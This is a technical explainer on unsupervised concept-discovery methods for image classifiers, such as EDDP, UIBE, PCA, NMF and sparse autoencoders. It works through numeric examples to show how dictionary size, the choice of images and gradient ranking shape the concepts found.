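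The researcher runs every picture through the encoder and keeps each patch embedding as a separate data point. Averaging the patch embeddings of a street scene would blend its sky, road and cars into one vector, while a single patch usually shows only one or two things. With a 7-by-7 grid, 63,000 pictures give about three million patch embeddings.

The next choice is the size of the dictionary, which is as much a guess here as in the one-class methods. Doumanoglou and colleagues tried three-quarters, seven-eighths and all of the number of dimensions in the latent space, or 384, 448 and 512 directions for ResNet18.

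Network Dissection uses annotated images to label the finished directions automatically, naming each detector after the concept whose marked regions it overlaps best. In one EDDP dictionary of 512 directions, 407 detectors reached an IoU above 0.04 with some concept. This threshold is lenient, because a detector's map and a marked region of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area to reach it.

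Those 407 detectors had only 269 different names, so a single dictionary doesn't get rid of near-duplicates. But some detectors with the same name cover different examples. When Doumanoglou and colleagues merged the detectors that shared a name, average recall (the share of a concept's patches that the detector finds) rose from 0.20 to 0.35, while precision (the share of detected patches that contain the concept) fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

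Only after all this does anyone need to ask about a class.

### A few concepts per patch

A patch of a red car is "car" and "red", but not "plane", "sky" or "white". So if a set of detectors matches human concepts, only a few of them should respond to any one patch. Doumanoglou and colleagues based their 2023 method, UIBE (Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction), on this observation. They search for a set of detectors where only a few respond to each patch, hoping that these detectors will match human concepts.

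Each detector has a decoding direction wᵢ, a threshold bᵢ and a margin Mᵢ. Its response to a patch embedding x is

yᵢ = σ((wᵢ · x − bᵢ) / Mᵢ),

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A response above 0.5 means that the patch lies on the concept's side of the threshold. To measure how widely the responses are spread, UIBE rescales them to sum to one and calculates their entropy:

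qᵢ = yᵢ / Σⱼ yⱼ

sparsity loss = average over all patches of −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

In the example with five detectors, the entropy is 0 if only one responds, 1 if two respond equally, and about 2.3 if all five respond equally. Gradient descent adjusts the directions and thresholds to lower the average entropy.

The rescaling hides weak responses. If "car" responds with 0.35 and the others with 0, then q is 1 for "car" and the entropy is 0, even though a response of 0.35 counts as negative. UIBE therefore adds a maximum activation loss, −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ, which is 1.51 in this case and approaches 0 as the response approaches 1. Together, the two losses push a few detectors to respond close to 1 on each patch and the rest close to 0.

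A useless solution in which one detector responds to every patch and the others to none would still satisfy both. UIBE rules this out by penalising detectors that respond to too few patches. Another loss favours a wide margin between the patches on either side of each threshold.

The entropy loss favours one label per patch, even when two are right. For the red car, the correct answer "car and red" has a loss of 1, whereas "car" alone has a loss of 0. EDDP uses a version of this loss, and on ResNet18 its 512 detectors gave an average of 1.28 positive detections per patch, compared with 3.08 for detectors that Doumanoglou and colleagues trained on human labels for the same concepts. The EDDP dictionary also contained only one direction named after a colour, but the loss may not be the cause, because plain PCA and NMF found no colours in the same layer.

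### Why the 2023 method kept right angles

UIBE requires all its directions to be at right angles. Doumanoglou and colleagues defend this with the example of "car" and "red", which are roughly independent. If the angle between the decoding directions for these two concepts were less than 90 degrees, some patches would count as red just because they show a car.

When there are many concepts, their vectors cannot all be much more than 90 degrees apart, even though concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree", might call for a wider angle. Doumanoglou and colleagues placed vectors to make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible, and with more than 64 vectors that angle was close to 90 degrees. This matches the geometric limit, which is about 90.9 degrees for 65 vectors in any number of dimensions.

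The argument fails for concepts that occur together. A patch with a car wheel is also part of a car, so the wheel and car detectors should often respond together. Doumanoglou and colleagues say that UIBE does not handle this case.

If there are as many detectors as dimensions, all at right angles to each other, then the direction that encodes a concept must also be the direction that detects it. For example, an encoding direction that affects only the "car" detector must be at right angles to all the other detectors, and the only such direction is the "car" detector's own.

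### Tying the directions to the predictions

UIBE doesn't use the head, so it could find a neat division of the patches that doesn't affect any prediction. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) added a loss to address this.

For each patch that a detector responds to, the method moves the embedding backwards along the detector's direction until it falls below the detector's threshold. It then runs the head on the altered embeddings and rewards uncertain predictions. A network may recognise a park by its people, trees and benches, for example, so its prediction should be uncertain once these are removed.

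Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the loss on a ResNet50 trained on Moments in Time, a collection of short videos labelled by action. A score that counts each concept name once, and gives more credit for better detection, rose from 18.47 with UIBE to 26.94 with the loss. A similar score that counts every detector, even those that share a name, rose only from 124.73 to 131.73, so the loss mainly increased the variety of concepts.

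They also tuned the loss weights on benchmarks with annotated concepts, and they recommend these weights for data without annotations. Human labels therefore somewhat influenced the method's settings, but not the losses themselves.

### Learning encoding directions as well

EDDP drops the right-angle constraint and learns an encoding direction for each detector. In place of that constraint, it gives more weight to patches that many detectors select and limits how many patches each detector can select, with a minimum of 400 and a maximum of 50,000 for ResNet18.

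In a comparison on ResNet18 with 448 directions, before any use of the head, no longer keeping the directions at right angles raised average precision from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered recall from 0.30 to 0.22. The detectors produced fewer false positives but missed more examples of their concepts. The score for distinct concepts rose from 26.4 to 29.0.

Doumanoglou and colleagues assume that a patch embedding is a sum:

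x = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + distractors + c.

Here sᵢ is the encoding direction of concept i, αᵢ is the amount of the concept in the patch, and c is a constant vector shared by all patches. The estimate of sᵢ is called a signal vector and written ŝᵢ. It comes from the covariance formula given earlier, cov[x, zᵢ] / var[zᵢ], where zᵢ = wᵢ · x, but uses only the patches in which detector i finds the concept.

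A small example shows why this restriction matters. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the amount of car and the amount of tree, so the true encoding direction of "car" is (1, 0). Car patches contain 4 or 6 units of car and 0 or 2 of tree. Tree patches contain 0 or 2 units of car and 4 or 6 of tree. All four combinations occur in each group.

Over all eight patches, the variance of the car amount is 5, and its covariance with the tree amount is −4. The formula gives (1, −0.8), so "adding a car" would also remove tree. The second number is negative only because car patches are not tree patches. Among the four car patches, the two amounts vary independently, so their covariance is 0 and the formula correctly gives (1, 0).

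The restriction works only if the amounts of each concept are independent within the chosen patches, as Doumanoglou and colleagues assume. It corrects for concepts that exclude each other, but if patches with more car also tend to have more wheel, the estimate for "car" will still include some wheel.

The formula also requires zᵢ to measure only concept i. In the earlier example of stripes and grass, (1, −1) measured the stripes correctly because it was at right angles to the encoding direction of grass. EDDP encourages this with an orthogonality loss on the cosines between each decoding direction and the encoding directions of all the other concepts. Unlike UIBE's constraint, this loss doesn't restrict the angles between decoding directions. The decoding directions should also be at right angles to the distractors, but EDDP doesn't estimate those.

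EDDP optimises the detectors and encoding directions together because the detectors determine the encoding directions and the orthogonality loss links the two. It starts with detectors at right angles, lets the angles vary, calculates initial signal vectors and then adjusts everything at once. In this last stage, it minimises the sparsity loss and a loss based on the head while keeping the other losses below set targets.

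### Moving to where every detector is undecided

The loss based on the head, Uncertainty Region Alignment, rests on the hypothesis that if an activation is ambiguous about every concept, the network's prediction should be uncertain too. EDDP moves each patch embedding to a point x′ where every detector is exactly at its threshold, so that wᵢ · x′ = bᵢ for all i. It then runs the head on the moved embeddings and rewards high entropy in the class probabilities.

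Take the patch (4, 3) from the earlier example, and treat grass as a second concept instead of a distractor. The decoding directions are (1, −1) for stripes and (0, 1) for grass, and the patch has one unit of stripes and three of grass. Let the thresholds be three units for stripes and two for grass. The patch then counts as grass without stripes. To make both detectors undecided, EDDP has to add two units of stripes and remove one of grass:

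(4, 3) + 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (5, 2).

The 2024 method would only have moved the patch away from grass, because grass was the only concept detected. Moving back along (0, 1) to the threshold gives (4, 2), where the presence of grass is uncertain but stripes are still clearly absent. Doumanoglou and colleagues regard this as a flaw, since the confident absence of a concept can also be evidence for a class.

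Only one point satisfies both equations when there are two detectors in two dimensions. Infinitely many points satisfy the equations for 448 detectors in 512 dimensions, and the two versions of EDDP have different rules for selecting one. EDDP-U moves to the nearest point. EDDP-C allows only moves that add or remove the learned concepts along their encoding directions, so the loss affects those directions too. If there are as many independent directions as dimensions, only one undecided point exists and both versions lead to it.

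The method uses the head without requiring anyone to name a class. Entropy depends only on how evenly the probabilities are spread, so the loss would be the same if "kitchen" and "driveway" swapped places in the list of outputs.

The full set of classes still influences which concepts are found. A head trained to tell scenes apart is likely to lead to different concepts from one trained on dog breeds. If a concept affects no class, moving along its encoding direction doesn't change the head's output, so this loss neither helps nor hinders its discovery.

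The hypothesis is also doubtful because a head can have constants that favour some classes when there is no evidence either way, so ambiguous activations needn't lead to uncertain predictions. Training on real networks did not fully test the hypothesis, because Doumanoglou and colleagues got better results by moving the embeddings only a random 10% to 50% of the way.

They measured the effect by counting the encoding directions that influenced at least one class significantly more than noise directions did.

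| Network | Directions | Without the head | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (scenes) | 448 | 291 | 264 | 304 |
| EfficientNet (ImageNet) | 1,120 | 93 | 107 | 673 |
| ResNet50 (actions) | 1,792 | 370 | 393 | 1,353 |

EDDP-C makes large gains on EfficientNet and ResNet50. But it also includes the orthogonality loss, which EDDP-U leaves out, so the table alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from the head. On ResNet18 the result hardly changed, and the number of significant direction-class pairs fell from 2,104 to 1,692.

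### A test with known directions

Nobody knows the true encoding directions of a real network, so Doumanoglou and colleagues first built artificial data with known directions. They chose three concepts and two distractors, each with a random direction in eight dimensions. Each image had two patches, each patch was assigned one concept, and each of the three classes was a different pair of concepts. A patch contained between 2.75 and 5 units of its assigned concept and up to 2.25 units of each of the others, plus random amounts of the distractors. They generated 1,000 images per class and trained a small network that averages the two patches and applies a linear layer. The network classified 96.33% of test images correctly.

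They first gave the covariance formula the true amounts of each concept. It recovered the encoding directions perfectly when it used only the patches that contained the concept, but was less accurate when it used all patches, as the car and tree example would suggest.

EDDP was then run without labels. Each of its three detectors matched one concept with an IoU of 1.0, and the signal vectors again lined up with the true encoding directions. The detectors' estimates of the concept amounts had a root-mean-square error of 0.06 after subtracting the means. Without the orthogonality loss, the detectors still separated the concepts, but the error rose to 0.31 and the encoding directions were less accurate.

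These errors are in the amounts, not the directions. They are roughly 4% and 21% of the standard deviation of the true amounts, which is about 1.45. The second case shows that a detector can classify every patch correctly and still measure the amount of the concept poorly.

PCA, NMF and k-means could not have solved this problem. The true directions were not at right angles, which rules out PCA, and they had negative entries, which rules out NMF. K-means would return the centres of groups of activations, whose coordinates are all positive because of a large constant in the data.

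The test also favoured EDDP in other ways. The data followed the method's assumptions, EDDP was given the number of concepts (three), and the gap between 2.25 and 2.75 units separated patches with and without a concept. None of these conditions holds in a real layer. The experiment therefore shows that EDDP can recover the right directions if its model of the activations is correct, but does not test whether that model fits a trained network.

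Doumanoglou and colleagues designed a check for real networks that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They start with an image in which a detector finds its concept, then repeatedly change the pixels to increase the detector's output at the positions where it found the concept. The activations move as the image changes, and the line that best fits their path should point along the learned encoding direction. The cosine between this line and the encoding direction was above 0.7 for about 90% of the directions they sampled in ResNet18 and EfficientNet.

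Two random vectors in 512 dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so this agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is still fairly loose, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, the same angle as between the encoding and decoding directions of stripes in the earlier example.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on all images

Sparse autoencoders can also search the whole latent space. They are trained to reconstruct activations, so they have to represent anything that makes up much of the activation, whether or not the head uses it. EDDP doesn't have to reconstruct activations, so it can ignore distractors.

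A sparse autoencoder usually has many more directions than the layer has dimensions, but Doumanoglou and colleagues never used more directions than dimensions. They say that EDDP could use more, but some of its conditions would then hold only approximately. For example, with 1,000 detectors in 512 dimensions, generally no point lies on every detector's decision boundary, and the decoding directions cannot all be at right angles to every other concept's encoding direction.

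*Discover-then-Name* (2024) is an early example of the approach in vision. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, then names each learned direction after the word with the closest text embedding. It uses classes only in the last step, when it trains a linear layer to predict them from the named concepts. The naming step works because CLIP places images and texts in the same space. An ordinary classifier has no text embeddings, so its directions have to be named another way.

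Many directions in a large dictionary are also of little use. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to look for biases in image datasets, kept 3,103 directions, about 10% of the total. A dictionary's size is therefore a poor guide to how many useful concepts it contains.

Two training runs can also produce very different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reduces this variation by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This ties the directions to the data. If all activations are non-negative, however, the strict form of the constraint could not return the negative entries required in the artificial test. A relaxed version allows small departures from the averages.

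No experiment has settled whether EDDP or a sparse autoencoder finds better concepts in an image classifier. Doumanoglou and colleagues left that comparison for future work.

### Asking about a class afterwards

With a finished dictionary, one can ask what each concept contributed to a particular prediction, without any further training. At the last convolutional layer, one unit of concept i adds w_c · ŝᵢ to the logit of class c, much as in ICE. The difference is that EDDP measures the amount of a concept against a baseline, an artificial activation about which the head is uncertain. The contribution of concept i at patch p is

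(w_c · ŝᵢ) × (amount in the patch − amount in the baseline).

Plotting this for every patch gives a concept contribution map, and averaging it over the patches gives the concept's contribution to the logit.

For the same patch (4, 3) and baseline (5, 2), suppose that the zebra class has the weight vector (2, −1). One unit of stripes then adds 2 to the logit, and one unit of grass adds 2 − 1 = 1. The patch has two fewer units of stripes and one more unit of grass than the baseline, so stripes contribute −4 and grass contributes +1. The total of −3 equals the patch's logit of 5 minus the baseline's logit of 8. ICE measures contributions from an empty activation, so it would give the patch's single unit of stripes a contribution of +2. Both values are valid, but ICE's measures the effect of the stripes that are present, while EDDP's also reflects how many are missing compared with the baseline.

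Doumanoglou and colleagues apply this to a photograph that ResNet18 correctly classified as a baseball field, with a logit of 19.7 compared with 0.0003 for the baseline. The concepts that raised the logit most were the batter's box and the baseball stadium, along with the absence of a train and of a forest road. A train counts against "baseball field", and the photograph had less of the train concept than the baseline, so multiplying the two negative numbers gives a positive contribution. A bright area on a contribution map therefore doesn't necessarily contain the concept.

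The sum also includes a correction for decoding directions that pick up some of the other concepts, and an unexplained residual of 0.2816, about 1.4% of the difference. The small residual is little evidence of the concepts' quality, because this dictionary had 512 directions for 512 dimensions, and any 512 independent directions could account for the whole difference, regardless of what they represented.

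The correction changed the sign of the contribution for several concepts, including sky, wall and train. The absence of a train was supposedly one of the absences that helped most, so that part of the explanation depends on the correction and not on the detector's output for the picture.

The same dictionary can be used to test how changing the concepts in an image affects the prediction. In a photograph of a driveway, Doumanoglou and colleagues used the encoding directions to remove the concept "road" from the relevant patches and add "building". The prediction changed from "driveway", at 69%, to "apartment building", at 22%. When they instead replaced the building in the original photograph with an airplane, the prediction changed to "runway", at 57%.

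In a stricter test, they planted a flaw themselves. They trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks in pictures of chess pieces, and stamped the word "rook" on half of the rook pictures. With the stamp on every test picture, the network classified everything as a rook, and its accuracy dropped from 93% to 34%. EDDP analysed the training pictures without class labels and returned six directions. One detected the stamp with an IoU of 0.85, and its encoding direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction calculated from known examples. Moving activations along this encoding direction consistently raised the probability of "rook" and lowered the probabilities of the other two pieces.

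They then subtracted the stamp's encoding direction wherever the detector found it. Accuracy on stamped pictures rose to 65%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by one percentage point. Subtracting the decoding direction instead did not improve accuracy, and neither did nine of ten random directions. This is good evidence that EDDP had found how the network represents the stamp, although the repair was incomplete. They report success with six directions, but they already knew about the stamp. Someone who didn't would have had to guess how many directions to use and then recognise the stamp among the results.

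## How the choice of images changes the directions found

PCA, NMF and k-means do not use class labels. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018), an early application of NMF to image classifiers, stacks the patch embeddings of all the chosen images into one matrix. The order of the rows does not affect the result, so the choice of images matters only because it determines which rows are in the matrix.

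For PCA, one can work out exactly how this choice changes the directions.

### Variation within classes and between them

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes PCA as returning the top eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its top eigenvector is the direction along which the activations vary most.

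Suppose the pool contains several classes. Let m be the mean of all activations and m_c the mean for class c. For an activation x from class c,

x − m = (x − m_c) + (m_c − m).

The covariance matrix is the average of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ. Multiplying this out gives a term for each bracket and two cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because the deviations from a class's own mean cancel out within that class. This leaves

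pooled covariance = average covariance within the classes + covariance of the class means,

where each class counts in proportion to its share of the activations. PCA on a single class uses only that class's own covariance, so differences between classes play no part in it.

Suppose a pool of images is half zebras and half horses. The first coordinate measures stripes and the second measures grass, both relative to the pool average. Zebras have a mean of (3, 0) and horses a mean of (−3, 0). Within each class, stripes and grass vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. The difference between the class means adds 9 to the pool's variance in stripes and nothing to its variance in grass.

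| Pool | Variance in stripes | Variance in grass | First PCA direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras only | 1 | 4 | Grass |
| Zebras and horses | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Stripes |

Someone who kept only the first direction would conclude that the layer represents grass if they used the zebra photographs, and stripes if they used the mixed pool. In this example only the order of the directions changes, but the directions themselves can also change. If the class means were at (3, 3) and (−3, −3), the first pooled direction would be about (0.65, 0.76), which mixes stripes and grass.

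The clusters found by k-means change in the same way. If variation in the original example is bell-shaped, k-means with two clusters would divide the zebra patches into grassy and less grassy ones, with centres near (3, 1.6) and (3, −1.6). On the mixed pool, it would separate zebras from horses, with centres near (3, 0) and (−3, 0).

These results depend on subtracting the mean. Plain SVD doesn't subtract it, so it ranks directions by average square instead of variance. For zebras alone, the average square is 10 for stripes (a variance of 1 plus a squared mean of 9) and 4 for grass, so SVD would put stripes first even without any horses. NMF doesn't subtract the mean either, so features that all zebra patches share also influence the directions it finds.

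How much the class means differ depends on the layer. Near the output, training tends to pull the activations of each class together and push the class means apart, a pattern called neural collapse. *MASIL* (2023), a method for learning new classes from a few images, relates this pattern to an NMF "concept bank" built from all categories. If the collapse were complete, activations would not vary within a class, so one-class PCA would find no directions. Pooled PCA would find only directions that separate classes, at most 364 for the 365 scene types of Places365.

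Class differences dominate less in patch embeddings than in pooled activations. The class means are the same in both, but averaging each image's patches removes the variation among those patches, so class differences make up a larger share of the remaining variation.

### What pictures of one class cannot show

A pool of pictures from one class can show that the network represents a concept in those pictures, but not whether the concept is specific to the class. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) clusters pictures of one class into concepts separately at each layer, then measures how much the concepts in one layer contribute to those in later layers. For "tow truck" in the network VGG16, the concepts include oriented patterns and the colour brown at an early layer, and wheels and asphalt deeper in the network. Brown is surely not specific to tow trucks, but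 confirming this would require pictures of other classes.

An importance score measures how strongly the tow truck logit responds to asphalt, but not whether asphalt helps the classifier distinguish tow trucks from other classes. Asphalt may raise the "ambulance" and "minibus" logits just as much. If it raised every logit equally, the probabilities would not change.

In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) address this by including images of the other classes. They calculate how strongly a class's score responds to a concept in images of that class, then subtract the average response in all other images. If the zebra score responds to grass by 2 units both in zebra pictures and elsewhere, the difference is 0, and they treat grass as a bias rather than something that distinguishes zebras. With images of only one class, they could not calculate the number to subtract. They acknowledge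 that these scores become impractical with many classes, so a concept's final score uses only the class with the largest difference.

### What a broad pool tends to lose

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 classes of equal size, with the same amount of variation within each. A concept that occurs in only one class and explains 30% of the variation there explains about 0.3/1,000 = 0.03% of the within-class variation across the pool. Its share of the total variation is even smaller, because the total also includes the differences between class means.

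By comparison, the 512 directions that PCA can return for ResNet18 each explain about 0.2% of the variance on average. The rare concept is therefore likely to rank low or be mixed with other things in a single direction, although it would probably come first or second in a search of its own class.

Being unique to one class barely makes the concept easier to find in the pooled images. The concept may shift that class's mean away from all the others, but the shift adds little to the pooled variance when the class is a thousandth of the pool. A class mean 10 units away from the rest adds about 0.1, whereas the same gap between two classes of equal size would add 25.

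Concepts that many classes share explain much more of the variation across a pool of all classes than concepts found in only one. A concept that explained 30% of the variation in 200 of the 1,000 classes would explain 6% of the variation across the pool. A broad pool therefore favours common concepts such as grass and sky over those that distinguish two breeds of terrier.

This arithmetic applies most directly to PCA. NMF and sparse autoencoders also minimise squared error, so a direction for a rare concept improves their objective only slightly, but a large dictionary may still have room for it. EDDP uses the number of patches rather than variance, and its minimum of 400 patches per detector on ResNet18 is only about 0.013% of those in Broden.

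A researcher can also choose a pool between these extremes, such as ten related classes. The same rare concept would then explain up to 3% of the variation instead of 0.03%. *SCE* (2024) extracts concepts shared by related ImageNet classes, using a version of NMF that processes the data in stages.

### When NMF returns single neurons

The number of directions also has to be interpreted differently in a broad pool, most clearly with NMF. If the dictionary has as many directions as the latent space has dimensions, UVᵀ can equal the activation matrix A exactly, without any search, when V is the identity matrix and U is A. Each direction is then a single neuron (one coordinate of the latent space), and its amounts are that neuron's activations. This solution satisfies NMF's non-negativity constraints because activations after a ReLU, the usual activation function, are never negative.

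No other dictionary can have a lower error, so the objective never favours another dictionary over the neurons. Others may do equally well, though. For example, the neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly reconstruct the activations (4, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), but so do the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Which pair NMF returns depends on where the optimisation starts.

A broader pool of images leaves fewer sets of directions that fit the data exactly. If the pool also includes (5, 0) and (0, 5), the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) no longer work, because (5, 0) would require a negative amount of (1, 2). Only the neurons' own directions, possibly rescaled or reordered, still give an error of zero. Real patches seldom activate just one neuron, but a more varied pool is more likely to contain patches that nearly do.

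When NMF looks for 25 directions for one class in a 512-dimensional space, it has to group neurons that are active together, which is how it finds something like "wheel". A search of the whole space for 512 directions doesn't require any grouping, because there are as many directions as dimensions. Using 25 directions in both searches wouldn't make them equivalent, since 25 may be plenty for zebras but far too few for a thousand classes.

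The size of a dictionary also affects how people use it. In studies with 125 participants, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that participants recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when explanations used 8 concepts, but only 57% when they used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32. A typical one-class dictionary stays within that limit, but one with 512 directions far exceeds it.

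### Finding grass again and again

When each class has its own dictionary, grass can appear separately in those for zebras, cows, golf balls and lawnmowers, and wheels in those for police vans and fire engines. The website *LENS Project* displays a vision model's concepts class by class. Its concepts for "espresso" include the handle of the cup, which may well also appear under other classes.

One way to detect such repeats is to calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in another, and count pairs above a chosen threshold as the same concept. This works when two searches return nearly the same vector, but it can miss a match when one search splits a concept that the other keeps whole.

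For example, let the three coordinates stand for green colour, long blades and mown turf. The golf search finds two grass directions, (1, 1, 0) for the rough and (1, 0, 1) for the putting green. The zebra search finds a single grass direction, (2, 1, 1). Its cosine with each golf direction is 0.87, so with a threshold of 0.9, one would conclude that the golf dictionary lacks the zebras' grass, although that direction is exactly the sum of the two golf directions.

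Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) describe the same problem in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. If one dictionary has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout and another has two, the best one-to-one match is poor even though both dictionaries contain the same information. RSVC, their method for comparing the concepts of two networks, trains a linear regression to predict the amounts of a concept in one network from all the activations of the other. It then measures how well the predictions correlate with the true amounts. This usually gave a higher similarity than the best single match.

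Within one network this regression would be too easy, because both dictionaries describe the same activations. A better check is to measure how well a combination of one dictionary's directions can rebuild a direction from the other. In the grass example, the reconstruction error would be zero.

Two NMF directions can also have a high cosine without representing the same concept, because neither has negative entries. Two vectors of 512 random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine of about 0.75. NMF directions tend to contain more zeros, because non-negativity encourages sparsity, as Fel and colleagues note for CRAFT. This lowers the cosine expected by chance, but one still needs to know its value before choosing a threshold. The cosines between clearly different concepts, such as grass and wheels, give a rough estimate.

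Repeated directions are easier to handle in a shared dictionary because there is only one list to check. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* uses NMF to learn one dictionary for all classes, then trains a sparse linear classifier that links each class to a few of the dictionary's directions.

### Explanations that change with the probe images

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how much explanations depend on the images. They studied methods that use labelled concepts. These methods need a probe dataset, which is a set of images in which people have marked the concepts. They explained the same network, a ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 images from Pascal.

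The explanations from the two datasets often disagreed. With ADE20k, the concepts that best predicted "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while with Pascal they were a plaything and a road. Of the 123 neurons named with Network Dissection, 60 got very different names from the two datasets, including one named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

In these two tests, the neurons stayed the same and only the labels available to describe them changed. The test with concept activation vectors is more relevant because the images determine the vector. For each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on each dataset. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

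Yet the vectors worked well on their own datasets. On a common measure of how well a classifier ranks examples with a concept above those without it, they averaged 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, compared with 50% for chance.

The concept activation vectors for a rock could differ between datasets even if the network represents a rock the same way in each. They are decoding directions, so they depend on what else is in the pictures, as the example of stripes and grass showed. In 512 dimensions, many different boundaries can also separate the same examples about equally well. Encoding directions might have been more similar across datasets. Some of the difference may also come from random sampling, and the cosine between vectors trained on two halves of the same dataset would help show how much.

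Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the differences come from what each dataset contains. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Unsupervised methods can follow this advice more easily because they can use the training images. Searching one class at a time departs from the advice by design, since the search uses only images of that class.

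Their experiments compare two broad pools of images and do not directly test one class against many. But they are also relevant to EDDP, because Broden includes images from both ADE20k and Pascal. Combining the datasets avoids having to choose between them, but the directions and their names still depend on the mixture.

### Experiments with one class and with many

To measure the effect of the image pool, one would run the same method on the same layer, first on each class separately and then on all classes together. ECLAD, the Visual Concept Connectome and RSVC don't isolate this effect. The Visual Concept Connectome uses images of one class and studies the connections between layers. RSVC also works class by class, but it varies the network. Its image pools usually differ slightly too, because each network's dictionary comes from the images that network assigns to the class.

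ECLAD searches all classes together. It combines each pixel's activations from several layers into one vector, then runs k-means on the vectors from the whole dataset. Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared it with ACE and ConceptSHAP. They ran ACE on each class separately and then combined the results, whereas ConceptSHAP learns a small set of concepts that preserve the network's predictions over the whole dataset. They used simple artificial images with known contents and some industrial photographs, and repeated the tests with five network architectures and 20 random seeds.

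In one artificial dataset, the network had to tell pictures of the letter A from pictures of the letter B, and every picture also contained a plus sign. In the published example, ECLAD found all three symbols. ACE found the B, the plus sign and several concepts made up of random background. ConceptSHAP found only the B, probably because recognising a B is enough to tell the two classes apart.

Across all runs, ECLAD located the relevant symbols about as well as ACE, and both did better than ConceptSHAP. The choice of images alone can't explain this ranking, because ECLAD and ConceptSHAP both used the whole dataset. The methods differ in so many other ways that the results don't show what would change if ACE used images from all classes instead of one.

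A smaller experiment does keep the method fixed. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) treats a concept as a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction, so jerseys of different colours, for instance, can belong to one concept. The method groups activations that can be written as combinations of one another, then uses PCA to find a few directions that span each group.

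They applied it to VGG16 and four ImageNet classes: beach wagon, pickup, tow truck and trailer truck. They extracted four concepts from each class and another four from all the classes together, 20 in total. They compared concepts using the Grassmann distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared angles between two subspaces. The number of angles equals the dimension of the smaller subspace, so a line that lies within a plane has a distance of zero from it. This makes the measure less sensitive to splitting. In the grass example, the distance would be zero because the zebra direction lies in the plane of the two golf directions.

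The wheel concepts were close to one another and far from the background concepts. When Vielhaben and colleagues mapped the four concepts most similar to the trailer truck's wheel onto test pictures, the maps were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the method finds the same regions of the latent space whether it searches one class or the combined pool.

This result is encouraging for shared concepts, but wheels are an easy case because all four classes have them, so combining the classes barely reduces their share of the variation. A tow truck's crane would be a harder test, since it occurs in only one of the four classes. The combined search was also limited to four concepts, while the separate searches had sixteen in total, so it must have merged or dropped anything that the classes didn't share. No one seems to have run a similar experiment with hundreds of unrelated classes,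 where the arithmetic implies much larger losses.

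## Ranking directions by class gradients, and why the ranking does not carry over

Two researchers who get the same directions from SVD can still report different concepts if each keeps only the few directions that matter most to the class they are studying.

*Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a procedure that uses gradients to re-rank the directions. When Doumanoglou and colleagues compared EDDP with PCA, they left this step out, calling it "not feasible, as gradients are tied to a specific class". Whether that is correct depends on what the ranking calculates.

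### From singular vectors to a ranking

The method takes N training images from all classes, stacks their pooled activations in a matrix Φ with one column per image, and decomposes it as

Φ = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are the singular vectors, each of length one. They are usually ordered by the singular values on the diagonal of Σ, which are computed without using the head.

To bring in the head, the method calculates the gradient of a class's score with respect to each image's activation. It then projects the activation and the gradient onto each singular vector, multiplies the two projections and averages over the images:

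score of direction j = average of (uⱼ · x̄) × (uⱼ · gradient).

Graziani and colleagues multiply how strongly a class responds to a direction by how much of that direction is present in the images, because either measure alone can mislead. A class may respond strongly to a direction that hardly occurs in the images, or only weakly to one that occurs in large amounts.

This example uses the earlier zebra weight vector (2, −1), a pooled activation of (4, 2), and the singular vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

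| Singular vector | Activation along it | Gradient along it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The picture contains twice as much of (0.6, 0.8) as of (0.8, −0.6), but the second direction adds more to the zebra logit and moves to the top of the ranking. The products add up to 6, the whole logit apart from its constant. With a linear head, the scores are therefore the kind of contributions ICE calculates, but for directions at right angles.

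A direction could still score highly for zebras simply because it scores highly for every class. The method therefore compares the zebra pictures with all the others:

z = (average in zebra pictures − average in other pictures) / standard deviation in other pictures.

If a direction averages 4.4 in zebra pictures and 0.4 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 2, then z is 2. If it averages 4.4 everywhere, z is 0. The M directions with the highest z become the candidate concepts for zebras, and people look at the pictures to decide what each direction stands for.

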